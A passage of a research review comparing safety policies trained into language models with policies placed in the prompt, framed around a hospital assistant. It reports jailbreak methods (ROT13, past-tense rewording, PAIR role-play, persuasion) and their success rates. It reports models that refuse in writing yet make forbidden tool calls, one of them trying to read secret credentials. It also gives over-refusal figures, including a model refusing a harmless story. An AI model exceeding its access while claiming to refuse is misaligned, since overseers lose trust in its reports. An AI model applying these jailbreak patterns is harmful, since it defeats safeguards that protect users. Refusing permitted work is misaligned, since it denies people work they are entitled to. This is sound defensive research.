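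Fine-tuning and putting the policy in the prompt both made the models refuse clearly more harmless requests, while distillation stayed closer to the baseline, so over-refusal did not depend only on whether the policy was trained in or prompted. The pattern was stronger in Llama-3.2-3B. With the policy in its prompt, that model gave slightly fewer unsafe answers on Fortress than after fine-tuning (9.4% against 10.2%), but it fully answered only 68.8% of the harmless requests, down from 92.0%.

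### Why the student did better than its teacher

On Qwen2.5-7B, the student gave unsafe answers less than half as often as the original model did with the policy in its prompt, so distillation did more than copy that model's behavior. One likely reason is that the teacher improved too. Its weights were a slowly moving average of the student's, so it became safer as the student did, and it also had the policy in its prompt.

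Unlike the prompted model, the student was also trained on well-chosen requests. When the researchers chose training requests at random instead of by score, the student's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak was 25.9% instead of 12.4%. That is still better than the prompted model's 33.3%, but worse than ordinary fine-tuning. So about two-thirds of distillation's lead over the prompt depended on choosing requests by score. The experiment compares a policy alone with a policy plus training examples, so it doesn't show how well a prompt containing both the policy and some worked examples would have done.

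The policy was also in the prompt every time, as it would be in a fixed system prompt. A search that sometimes missed the policy would produce more unsafe answers. On WildJailbreak, Qwen2.5-7B answered safely 66.7% of the time with the policy and 37.7% without it, which gives $a$ and $b$ in the earlier formula. If a search found the policy for 80% of these requests, and the requests it missed were no harder than the rest, unsafe answers would rise from 33.3% to about 39%.

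Other limits make the figures a poor forecast for the hospital. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers were testing their own method. Each test was a single message with no follow-up. WildJailbreak's disguised requests are designed to get past a refusal, so they are harder to handle than ordinary paraphrases. A nurse who asks about "the woman in bed 12" isn't trying to trick anyone, and a model might handle such a request much better, whether its policy is in the prompt or trained in.

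### A new policy for each profession

The paper also reports that its method "generalizes to medical, legal, and financial safety scenarios". The researchers used a separate policy for each field: the American Medical Association's ethical principles, the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct and the CFA Institute's code for financial professionals. The claim therefore does not mean that a model trained on one policy applied it in new fields.

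The method worked with all three policies. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from 1 to 5. On one test in each field, the average rating fell from 1.75 to 1.10 for medicine, from 3.94 to 2.08 for law and from 4.29 to 2.21 for finance. Compliance with harmless financial requests stayed at 99.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 85.6%. This is good evidence that the hospital could train a small model on its own policy without first collecting example answers, but it is no evidence that the training would extend to harms the policy leaves out.

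A real transfer test would need little new material, because the medical, legal and financial policies all contain a duty of confidentiality. Someone could train a model on the legal policy alone and then ask it for a patient's record.

### Training a model to recall its rules

Distillation leaves no visible sign of the policy in the model's answer. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, the model instead learns to bring up the relevant rule while it thinks. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the process:

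1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, put the relevant part of the written specification in the system prompt. Have the model write out its reasoning, with references to the specification, and then its answer.
3. Delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model that has access to the policies scores the answers.

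The rule counts as trained because the prompt contains nothing about it when a user writes. But once the model writes "this would release an identifiable record" in its reasoning, that sentence can guide its answer, much as writing out steps helped with edited facts.

OpenAI illustrates this with a request encoded in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The user wanted an untraceable way to take payments for a pornography site and told the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decoded the text in its reasoning, compared the request with the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and refused. The encoded request shares almost no words with a plain version, so matching familiar phrases would hardly have worked.

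In its announcement, OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. It also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but gives no figures for this and doesn't say whether the scenarios involved new wordings or new harms. The commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* notes that the test jailbreaks had been designed against models without this training. An attacker who knows that a model reasons about its policy can design jailbreaks to target that reasoning.

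Other researchers soon adapted the idea for open models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists SafeChain and STAR-1, two sets of training examples with written safety reasoning, and Context Reasoner, which bases its reasoning on regulations. It also describes work in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety, which suggests that long deliberation may not be necessary. Many of these projects use a strong model to teach a weaker one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined seven teacher models and six student models and found that an alignment gap remained after training, however capable the teacher was.

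### Refusals with and without reasoning

OpenAI compared models from different companies, which differed in much more than their safety training. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 70B on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful ones. One copy of each model learned to refuse the harmful requests directly, and another learned to reason before refusing them.

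GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers. For the reasoned answers, its prompt included guidelines to work in steps, reflect on its progress, give each step a safety score from 0 to 1 and take the scores into account at the end. The researchers kept only answers that followed the guidelines and refused, then removed the guidelines from the training prompts. The guidelines described how to think about a request but did not list particular harms.

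The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded. Jailbreak Chat is a collection of ready-made jailbreak prompts. Self Cipher tells the model to pretend it is communicating in code. Past Tense rewords the request as a question about how people used to do something harmful, and Persuasive Attack adds arguments for complying.

| Requests | 8B, refusals only (%) | 8B, with reasoning (%) | 70B, refusals only (%) | 70B, with reasoning (%) |
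|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Self Cipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past Tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasive Attack | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

Past Tense comes closest to ordinary paraphrase, because it changes little more than the grammar and leaves the topic explicit. Models that almost never complied with plain harmful requests complied with 40% to 50% of the Past Tense versions. Reasoning cut that rate by more than half, but models still complied substantially more often with the reworded requests than with the originals.

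More refusals did not reliably close that gap. The 8B model trained on refusals did better on Jailbreak Chat, Self Cipher and Persuasive Attack, but worse on Past Tense, when its training data had 800 harmful requests instead of 5,000 and fewer helpful ones. The models trained to reason did at least as well with the larger dataset as with the smaller one on every test. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that fine-tuning on a teacher model's refusals made jailbreaks in several languages succeed more often against every student model, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing refusals of borderline requests from the training data reduced or reversed the harm. Transfer to languages outside the training data varied with the base model.

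### Does a refusal-trained model already know better?

Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that a model trained only on refusals contains enough information to recognize most disguised attacks but doesn't use it consistently. To test this, they sampled many answers to each request from the models. The published version, retitled *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, counts an attack as unsuccessful if at least one answer is safe. With 64 answers per request, the success rate against the 8B model trained on refusals fell from 92% to 32% for Persuasive Attack and from 45.5% to 5% for Jailbreak Chat.

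This is a lenient test. A model that gave a safe answer only 5% of the time, independently on each try, would still give at least one safe answer in 64 tries 96% of the time. A real attacker who tries repeatedly needs only one unsafe answer. The experiment shows that the model could refuse, which gives the argument some support, but it does not show that the model reliably recognized the harm.

Written reasoning has a similar weakness, since a model's answer can contradict its correct judgement. In a smaller experiment, an 8B model trained only to reason in steps did no better on Jailbreak Chat than one trained on refusals (30.0% against 31.5%). When it was also trained to reflect and assign safety scores, the rate fell to 11.0%. In one case, though, it gave its draft the lowest safety score and then provided harmful advice anyway, much as models in the privacy leaks described earlier labelled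 information as sensitive and still disclosed it. Training it to base the final answer on the scores reduced the rate to 4.5%.

The results also depend on the model's starting point. When the researchers applied their method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, the success rate of Past Tense attacks fell from 21% to 6%, but that of Persuasive Attack fell only from 32% to 26%. Two methods that directly train a model's internal representations reduced Persuasive Attack's success rate to 2% and 4%. The paper's main tests of helpfulness cover programming, mathematics and tool use, so they don't measure whether the reasoning model more often refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

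### A new rule for a model that has learned to reason

One part of the study combines a trained rule with a rule in the prompt. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model answers it. Most of the successful rewrites used an invented role or scene, so the researchers wrote a guideline about such inventions and put it in the prompt before each request.

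| Model | PAIR attacks that succeed (%) | With the new guideline in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, refusals only | 96 | 96 |
| 8B, with reasoning | 68 | 14 |
| 70B, refusals only | 94 | 84 |
| 70B, with reasoning | 58 | 4 |

The same text gave one 8B model no protection but prevented most attacks on the other. How much a rule in the prompt helps can therefore depend on whether the model has been trained to work through the rules it is given, so comparing "the prompt" with "training" can mislead the hospital.

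The drop is probably larger than it would be with a new attack, since the researchers wrote the guideline after seeing which attacks succeeded and then tested it on PAIR again. They also don't report how the guideline affected harmless role play. A guideline that warns against invented scenes could easily lead a model to refuse fiction.

### When the policy worked better in the prompt

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, tested the same guideline both in the prompt and trained into the model, as *PolicyAlign* had done with a policy, but each model wrote its own guideline. It received a few harmful requests and harmless look-alikes from a set of jailbreaks and wrote rules for telling them apart. It then revised the rules four times, each time using examples of harmful requests it had missed and harmless ones it had refused, and kept the version that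 scored best in its own evaluation.

To train the guideline into the model, the researchers put it in the prompt, had the model answer requests, and kept the answers that correctly refused or complied. They then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the guideline removed from the prompt. These are the results on WildJailbreak for two Qwen3 models. The general policy is a prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies.

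| Model | Version | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Harmless look-alikes answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No guideline | 48.6 | 96.7 |
| | General policy in the prompt | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| | Own guideline in the prompt | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| | Own guideline trained in | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | No guideline | 52.4 | 96.2 |
| | General policy in the prompt | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| | Own guideline in the prompt | 92.4 | 96.2 |
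| | Own guideline trained in | 94.3 | 80.9 |

In the 8B model, the guideline worked better in the prompt than through training on both measures. In the 14B model, training made the answers slightly safer but led the model to refuse many more harmless requests. Human ratings differed from the automatic scores by about 7 percentage points on average, so the small differences in safety mean little, but the 13- and 15-point gaps on harmless requests are harder to dismiss.

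The content of the prompt explains part of the conflict with *PolicyAlign*. The 8B model was safer with the guideline trained in than with the general policy in its prompt, which matches the result in *PolicyAlign*. Prompting was safer than training only when the prompt contained a guideline written for this kind of attack. The training also differed, since Wang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples, while *PolicyAlign* used distillation with thousands of practice answers. In that study too, fine-tuning caused more over-refusal than distillation. Model family is a less likely explanation, because *PolicyAlign* also tested Qwen3-4B and distillation was again safer than the policy in the prompt, with 8.5% unsafe answers on WildJailbreak compared with 21.1%.

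More training would not have fixed the trained guideline's main fault, which was refusing harmless requests. As the number of fine-tuning examples grew, the 8B model's safe answers rose from 62.9% to 98.1%, but beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind it answered far fewer harmless requests. Adding DPO raised the share of harmless requests answered by only about one percentage point at either model size. In one case that DPO did fix, the fine-tuned model had reasoned that a whimsical story about a consensual embrace was acceptable and then refused to write it.

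### How the wording of a rule changes its reach

Every model in the in-context tests had a guideline in its prompt for every request, but the guideline's wording made a large difference. Qwen3-4B wrote a rule to respond as usual if a prompt was "clearly fictional, hypothetical, or within ethical boundaries". A user could easily get around this rule by inventing a story. Qwen3-8B's rule was to refuse the forbidden actions "even in a fictional context". When the researchers gave the 4B model the 8B model's guideline, its combined score for safety and helpfulness on WildJailbreak rose from 77.6% to 92.8%.

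The same pattern appeared across 15 guidelines for each of two attack sets. GPT-4o rated whether each guideline focused on the requested content, closed loopholes based on framing and drew a clear line. Those ratings correlated with the models' test scores at 0.78 on one set and 0.94 on the other. The guidelines came from only three models and included successive drafts of the same text, so they aren't 15 independent cases. The correlations still suggest an easy improvement for the hospital. "Do not release identifiable records without a recorded approval, whatever reason the user gives" should withstand reworded requests better than a rule that leaves the assistant to judge each user's reason.

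Written rules also seem to carry over differently from examples. On WildJailbreak, the 8B model answered safely 73.3% or 76.2% of the time with example requests and answers in its prompt, depending on how the researchers chose the examples. With a short written reminder to act responsibly, it answered safely 85.7% of the time. On the other attack set, MaliciousEducator, which disguises harmful requests as teaching material, the rate was 86.7% with the chosen examples and 62.2% with the reminder. Examples may work best when the new requests share a recognizable format, as those in MaliciousEducator do.

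### Transfer to another set of attacks

The trained guideline carried over well from WildJailbreak to MaliciousEducator. Fine-tuning on WildJailbreak data alone raised the 8B model's rate of safe answers on MaliciousEducator from 6.7% to 77.8%, and the 14B model's from 2.2% to 86.7%. Both models still answered at least 97% of the harmless requests in MaliciousEducator. This is stronger evidence of generalization than the WildJailbreak results, because the disguises came from a different source than the training data.

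This comparison doesn't show whether safety rules carry over better to related requests when they are trained into a model or put in its prompt. The guideline in the models' prompts for MaliciousEducator came from MaliciousEducator examples, so its higher scores of 93.3% and 88.9% reflect tailoring to that benchmark. A fair comparison would also test the models on MaliciousEducator with the WildJailbreak guideline in their prompts.

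The trained models were much weaker against attacks designed for them. The researchers ran two automated searches for jailbreaks, allowing about 12 attempts for each of 100 harmful requests. Against the 8B model, fine-tuning cut the searches' success rates from 76% to 51% and from 84% to 58%. Against the 14B model, the rates fell from 54% to 28% and from 82% to 58%. Adding DPO after fine-tuning usually made the models more vulnerable again, and it raised one search's success rate against the 14B model from 28% to 51%. The results don't include models with the guideline in their prompt, so it is unknown whether those models resist these attacks better than the trained ones.

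### Guards that learn particular policies

Many companies use a *guard model*, a separate model that judges whether a request, answer or action breaks a policy. Some guards are trained to enforce one policy. Others read whatever policy is in their prompt, which should let an owner change the rules without retraining. But training a guard to read policies can accidentally teach it the specific policies used in training. Augmented Policy Training, a method presented at the ACL conference in 2026, addresses this problem. The work behind it found that guards with a policy in the prompt still overfit the policies from their training.

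An extreme example comes from image moderation. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained each guard under one of five policies and tested it under all five. After fine-tuning on the policy at one end of the range, a guard labelled every image safe and scored 0% on the other four. Training on the policy at the opposite end also caused large drops. Reinforcement learning reduced the overfitting, but the guards still depended heavily on the policy they had learned.

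The likely cause is that a guard can ignore the policy text if the same input always has the same label during training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) removes this shortcut by showing the guard each training image twice, once with a policy that forbids it and once with a policy that allows it, so only the policy can determine the answer. The researchers also added policies, and reworded versions of them, for training only. The hospital could train a guard the same way, labelling one request for a record as forbidden under its own rule and allowed under another hospital's.

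Other results show how far variety in the training policies can take a guard:

- *DynaGuard* (2025) introduces a set of 40,000 policies with matching conversations, and a test set with human-written rules outside the scope of the training data.
- *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports strong results on outside tests for a Llama-3.1-8B guard that its developers trained to handle unfamiliar lists of harms.
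- *UniGuard* (2026) found a limit. Adding written policies to a small guard's training data raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same domain, but brought only minor gains on two others.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports the most encouraging figures. The researchers trained a guard to judge web agents' actions against written policies, leaving out one of five domains at a time and testing the guard on it. Accuracy averaged 90.8% on the omitted domains, compared with about 93% on domains included in training. This is consistent with the image study, which trained each guard on a single policy.

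Unlike guards fine-tuned for one task, guards that read a policy when they run can take on a new policy without retraining. However, according to *BARRED* (2026), they are less accurate than fine-tuned guards and need much larger models to reason about arbitrary policies. Guards also only judge whether a policy is followed, and a model can do that correctly without following the policy itself.

### The missing test of related harms

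A guard that handles a new domain has the policy for that domain in its prompt. It applies an unfamiliar rule to a case the rule covers, which is different from extending a familiar rule to a harm the rule doesn't mention. None of the studies described here measures the ability to extend a rule on its own.

*PolicyAlign* used a broad policy for its general tests and a new one for each profession. The experiment with reasoned refusals changed the disguise around a request, but there are no reported results for harms missing from the training data. MaliciousEducator and WildJailbreak may contain different harms as well as different disguises, but the results don't separate the two. SafeEdit changed the harmful question and kept the wrapper around it, but the wrapper may have triggered the refusal.

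For both kinds of rule, there is fairly good evidence on reworded requests and very little on related harms. Better scores on disguised requests don't show whether a rule covers related harms. A model could learn to recognize every harmful request framed as fiction and still treat re-identifying people in an anonymized dataset as an ordinary data task, because that request isn't disguised.

The hospital could test this with its own rule. It would train one copy of the assistant on requests to release records, put the same rule and examples in another copy's prompt, and leave re-identification out of both. It would then ask both copies, in plain words, to match anonymized rows to newspaper notices and to do harmless tasks on the same table, such as counting patients by age. If the requests were disguised, the hospital couldn't tell whether a failure came from the wording or the new kind of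 harm. The hospital should also test the unmodified assistant, since its developer's training may already make it refuse some of the requests.

*PolicyAlign*'s request writer is told to cover many kinds of violation, so it might invent re-identification requests without being asked. Someone would have to find these and remove them from the training data. Otherwise the test would measure the same thing as training on a rule's written-out consequences, which worked well for facts, but mostly for consequences stated in the training data.

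Distillation also depends on how the teacher behaves. If the teacher, which is the assistant with the rule in its prompt, doesn't recognize re-identification as a release of records, a copy trained to imitate it has no obvious way to learn the connection. The teacher's behaviour isn't a strict limit, since the student in *PolicyAlign* did better than the prompted model on disguised requests. But that teacher already refused the plain versions, so training only had to extend those refusals to new wordings.

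## Tool calls and multi-step plans

The rewording tests scored what models wrote, but the hospital's assistant can also query databases and send email. Refusals learned in text carry over only partly to such actions. Reminders and retrieved examples in the prompt help, and in some models they help a great deal. There is much less evidence on plans with many tool calls, and no experiment described here compares a trained rule with a retrieved one across a whole plan.

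### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* tested six models that were current in February 2026, in 17,420 runs. In each run, the model had four or five mock tools for a regulated field, such as finance, law or pharmaceuticals, and a system prompt that was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged it to use the tools. Most of the requests were for something the field's rules forbid, usually with a jailbreak. Code checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions.

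The table covers the runs with forbidden requests. Its last column shows how often a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final reply.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt (%) | No forbidden call, safety prompt (%) | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt (%) | Refused but called, safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 7 |
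| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 4 |

Claude looks far safer than the others mostly because it avoided tools. With the neutral prompt, it called no tool in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models did about equally badly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Similarly, DeepSeek's odd improvement with the tool-encouraging prompt came from making fewer calls of every kind.

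The last column corresponds to the 219 cases mentioned at the start, about 5% of the runs with forbidden requests and the safety prompt. The share is small partly because a run counts only if the model refuses in writing. Under the safety prompt, DeepSeek made a forbidden call in 31.3% of the runs where it refused in writing, compared with 1.0% for Claude. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 did so in 79.3% of such runs.

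A model writes its final reply after its tool calls, so it may sometimes fetch data, see what it is and then refuse to share it. If the data were a hospital record, the model would still have opened it without approval.

Some models recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. A rough keyword classifier found this pattern in 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs. In one run, while reasoning, Claude identified a jailbreak and resolved not to help with it, but then tried to read four secret credentials. It reasoned that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user had permission. An outside check blocked the calls in that run, but many other runs had no such check.

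### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* gave the models tools in every run, so it doesn't show how they would have answered in ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings in *Behavior Beyond Text*, using 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote one version of each request for plain chat and two for a model with tools, one of which added pressure. Among the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, they counted how many led to an unsafe call when it had tools.

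The definition of an unsafe call fits the hospital setting. Code flagged a call if, for example, it requested protected health information or left the approval ticket field empty. These checks flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests.

The last three columns give the share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call, without added pressure.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call after refusal, all system prompts (%) | With a neutral prompt (%) | With a safety reminder (%) |
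|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 63 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Command-R-7B | 67 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Refusing more in chat did not make a model safer with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often with tools. Command-R's figure is low mainly because it made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. Added pressure clearly worsened Qwen's results and somewhat worsened Mistral's, but had little effect on the other three models.

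The versions written for models with tools specified which tools to use, so both the wording and the setting changed. Some of the gap could therefore come from the models' ordinary weakness to rewording. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Tool Specifications Matter* by keeping each request identical. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in plain chat, but 3% when the prompt also described an agent's role, its tools and how to use them.

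### Why tools weaken a refusal

Pan and colleagues traced much of the effect to the format of the tool descriptions. They scored how strongly a model's internal state leaned towards refusal, using a refusal direction like the one described earlier. They calculated the chance that a random harmful request would score higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

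| Prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B | Separation of harmful from harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 |
| Plain chat, padded to the length of the agent prompt | 0.916 |
| Agent prompt with tool descriptions in the usual structured code format | 0.740 |
| The same, with nonsense words in place of tool names and descriptions | 0.776 |
| The same, with the tool descriptions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |

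Neither the length nor the meaning of the descriptions made much difference. Rewriting them as plain text recovered most of the separation, and two other small models showed the same general pattern. The original format may matter because, as Pan and colleagues suggest, developers train models to respond to it by calling a tool, so the format itself pushes the model towards acting.

The proposed remedy, SafeKeep, shows a model the plain-text descriptions while the model judges the request, and restores the structured ones only if the model judges the request safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The improvement depended on both the plain-text format and the extra judging step.

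Gupta and colleagues also found that in four of their five models the refusal signal was weaker when tools were present, with no clear change in Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker. But restoring the signal to its level in plain chat removed only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in the four models other than Gemma. It removed 90% in Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most cases where an unsafe call disappeared, the model made no call at all, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

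### Training on written refusals alone

Training on text might still improve a model's actions, even though the signal is weaker. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins* by giving seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool that fetches a web page. Each harmful request was to open a given page and use it for something harmful, such as explaining how to make a controlled substance. The matching harmless request was to summarize the same page.

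Before any extra training, the models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and for 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. In a third of the calls for harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The training data contained no tools or tool calls, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test.

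Training on words alone made three models less likely to call tools for harmful requests. The rate of these calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still made some calls for harmful requests, and they still made 95% to 99% of the harmless calls.

The other four models gave no clear evidence of transfer. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated the tokens that mark a tool call. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls also fell, to 80.7%. The experiment shows that transfer is possible, but it used one training run per model and a tool that only reads pages, so it can't show how often a developer should expect transfer. Opening a page is also less serious than sending patient data to an outside address.

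Before training, whether the models called the tool already depended more on the requested action than on the topic. Nawal and colleagues rewrote parts of 147 harmful requests. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one, such as "describe", changed the call rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for replacing the harmful topic. When a request kept the harmful topic but had a protective or educational aim, six of the seven models called the tool almost every time.

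This is encouraging for locality, since the hospital wants its assistant to distinguish counting patients from exposing them. But the rewrites also changed how natural and specific the requests sounded, so the harmful action may not account for all 19 points.

A model can also give a harmful answer without calling a tool. Mistral-7B gave harmful responses to 67.2% of harmful requests, mostly from its own knowledge, though it opened the page for only 7.8% of them. The hospital should check the assistant's text for names even when its log contains no lookup.

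### What a reminder in the prompt adds

An in-context rule can be as simple as a safety reminder in the system prompt. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, such a reminder cut Gemma-3-27B's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%. The reduction was proportionally smaller for Qwen3-14B, from 63% to 39%, and Mistral-7B's rate barely changed.

The safety prompt in *Mind the GAP* instructed models to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool. It reduced forbidden calls in all six models. The rate of runs without a forbidden call rose by 42 points for GPT-5.2 and by 15 for Claude, which had less room to improve. The prompt removed about three-quarters of Claude's unsafe runs, about 60% of GPT-5.2's and only about a fifth of DeepSeek's.

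Nawal and colleagues put warnings in both the system prompt and the tool description. Harmful calls fell from 57.4% to 43.2% on average across six models, a smaller effect than in any of the three cases where text-only training succeeded. Hermes-3 improved by 35.8 points, while Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse.

It is harder to tell whether these reminders also make a model refuse permitted requests. *Mind the GAP* included requests for permitted data, but mainly to check that its scoring code did not flag legitimate calls. A model that declined to fetch the data would have passed that check. The hospital would need to measure how often the assistant still completes the age-group count with the reminder in place.

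### Retrieving examples of good and bad tool use

Unlike a general reminder, a search can supply examples that resemble the request. In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Halloran (2026) used the same set of examples for retrieval and for training, making it one of the more direct comparisons of the two approaches. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data.

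The attacks in the study are requests that sound friendly but would carry out a known cyberattack through ten file-handling tools. In one, the user asks to peek into a program's logs, where there might be hints about credentials. Halloran used GPT-4o to turn 1,150 vulnerabilities from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities into such requests, using 1,035 for training and 115 for testing.

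For each attack in the training set, the preferred response was a refusal and the dispreferred response was the sequence of tool calls that would carry out the attack. The set also included 1,035 harmless requests, each with the right tool call as the preferred response and a wrong one as the dispreferred response.

Halloran's method, RAG-Pref, uses these pairs as follows.

1. Turn the user's request into an embedding.
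2. Find the preferred responses in the store whose embeddings are closest to it.
3. Find the closest dispreferred responses in the same way.
4. Add both sets to the prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred responses and avoid the dispreferred ones.

Safety Context Retrieval, described earlier, shows a model only harmful requests paired with refusals. RAG-Pref also shows it harmful tool calls, labelled as behaviour to avoid. The labels seem to matter, because ordinary retrieval without these labelled examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate.

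For the trained versions, Halloran used DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that adjusts DPO's loss according to whether each answer is safe. The table shows the average share of test attacks that each model refused.

| Model | Original (%) | DPO (%) | SafeDPO (%) | Retrieval (%) | DPO and retrieval (%) | SafeDPO and retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
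| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | 63 | 74 | 75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 28 | 58 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 64 | 68 | 64 |

Retrieval worked much better than training in every model except the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B. That model refused 28% of attacks with retrieved examples, slightly fewer than after DPO. It refused 40% after SafeDPO and 88% with both SafeDPO and retrieval, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. It seems the model could not make much use of the examples before training. By contrast, training on the pairs hardly changed the two DeepSeek models, with or without retrieval.

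### How much weight the 95% can bear

The comparison may not have used the strongest training available. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports using DPO to train a small set of added weights at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which is low for that kind of training. Longer training did not help one of the DeepSeek models much, and nine other versions of the DPO loss did no better on Llama-3.2-1B. But neither version tested ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, which changed tool calls in three of the models that Nawal and colleagues trained.

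GPT-4o also wrote both the stored examples and the test attacks, in the same friendly manner and covering the same ten tools and three kinds of attack. A search through 1,035 attacks is therefore likely to find something close to each test request. The 95% result shows that retrieved examples carry over well to new requests of a familiar kind, but not whether they would help with a kind of attack missing from the store, or with misuse of a database or email account.

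The 2026 version doesn't report whether the models also refused harmless tool requests. It measures helpfulness with two general chat benchmarks, but for those the store held ordinary preference data instead of attacks, so the results can't show whether attack examples in the prompt cause over-refusal.

The 2025 version tested 171 harmless tool requests and reports that the models accepted nearly all of them. But Halloran chose the automatic judge partly because it labelled none of the answers to those requests as refusals, so this choice largely guaranteed a good result. A second classifier then rechecked only harmless requests marked as refused and attacks marked as accepted, so its corrections could only improve the scores.

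Over-refusal is a real possibility here, since Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 95% result, also over-refused in the earlier test with alarming passages. The hospital could check for this by running its ordinary requests with the attack examples in the prompt and having a person read the answers.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed by trying again. The 2025 version reports how often a model refused an attack on all ten attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was 73.4% with retrieval and 79.8% with DPO and retrieval, although the average refusal rate with DPO and retrieval was 97%. All these figures count written refusals instead of tool calls that ran, and *Mind the GAP* shows that a model can refuse in writing and still make a forbidden call.

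### Harm that no single call contains

Most of the tests so far score each call separately, which works when a single call is forbidden in itself. In the hospital's tool plan, the assistant queries admissions, joins them to the billing table and emails the result. The last call contains only an address and a file name, so a check must also cover what the earlier calls put in the file to detect that the email would release names and diagnoses.

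Attackers can combine individually harmless calls to produce a harmful result. *Mind the GAP* cites an experiment in which this worked more than 90% of the time. The paper's own method checks one call at a time, which it lists as a limitation.

A check before each call can avoid the problem if it has the right information. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guard evaluates each proposed call using the user's request, every earlier call and its result, and a description of the tools if there is one. For the hospital, the record of earlier calls would have to list the columns in each file, because the guard can't infer them from a file name such as "report.csv".

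The assistant needs the same information to apply a trained rule. Training could teach it that emailing names with diagnoses is forbidden, but the weights don't record what is in today's file. If the assistant doesn't keep track of the file's contents, it can't tell whether the rule applies, even if it has learned the rule perfectly.

### Searching by goal or by step

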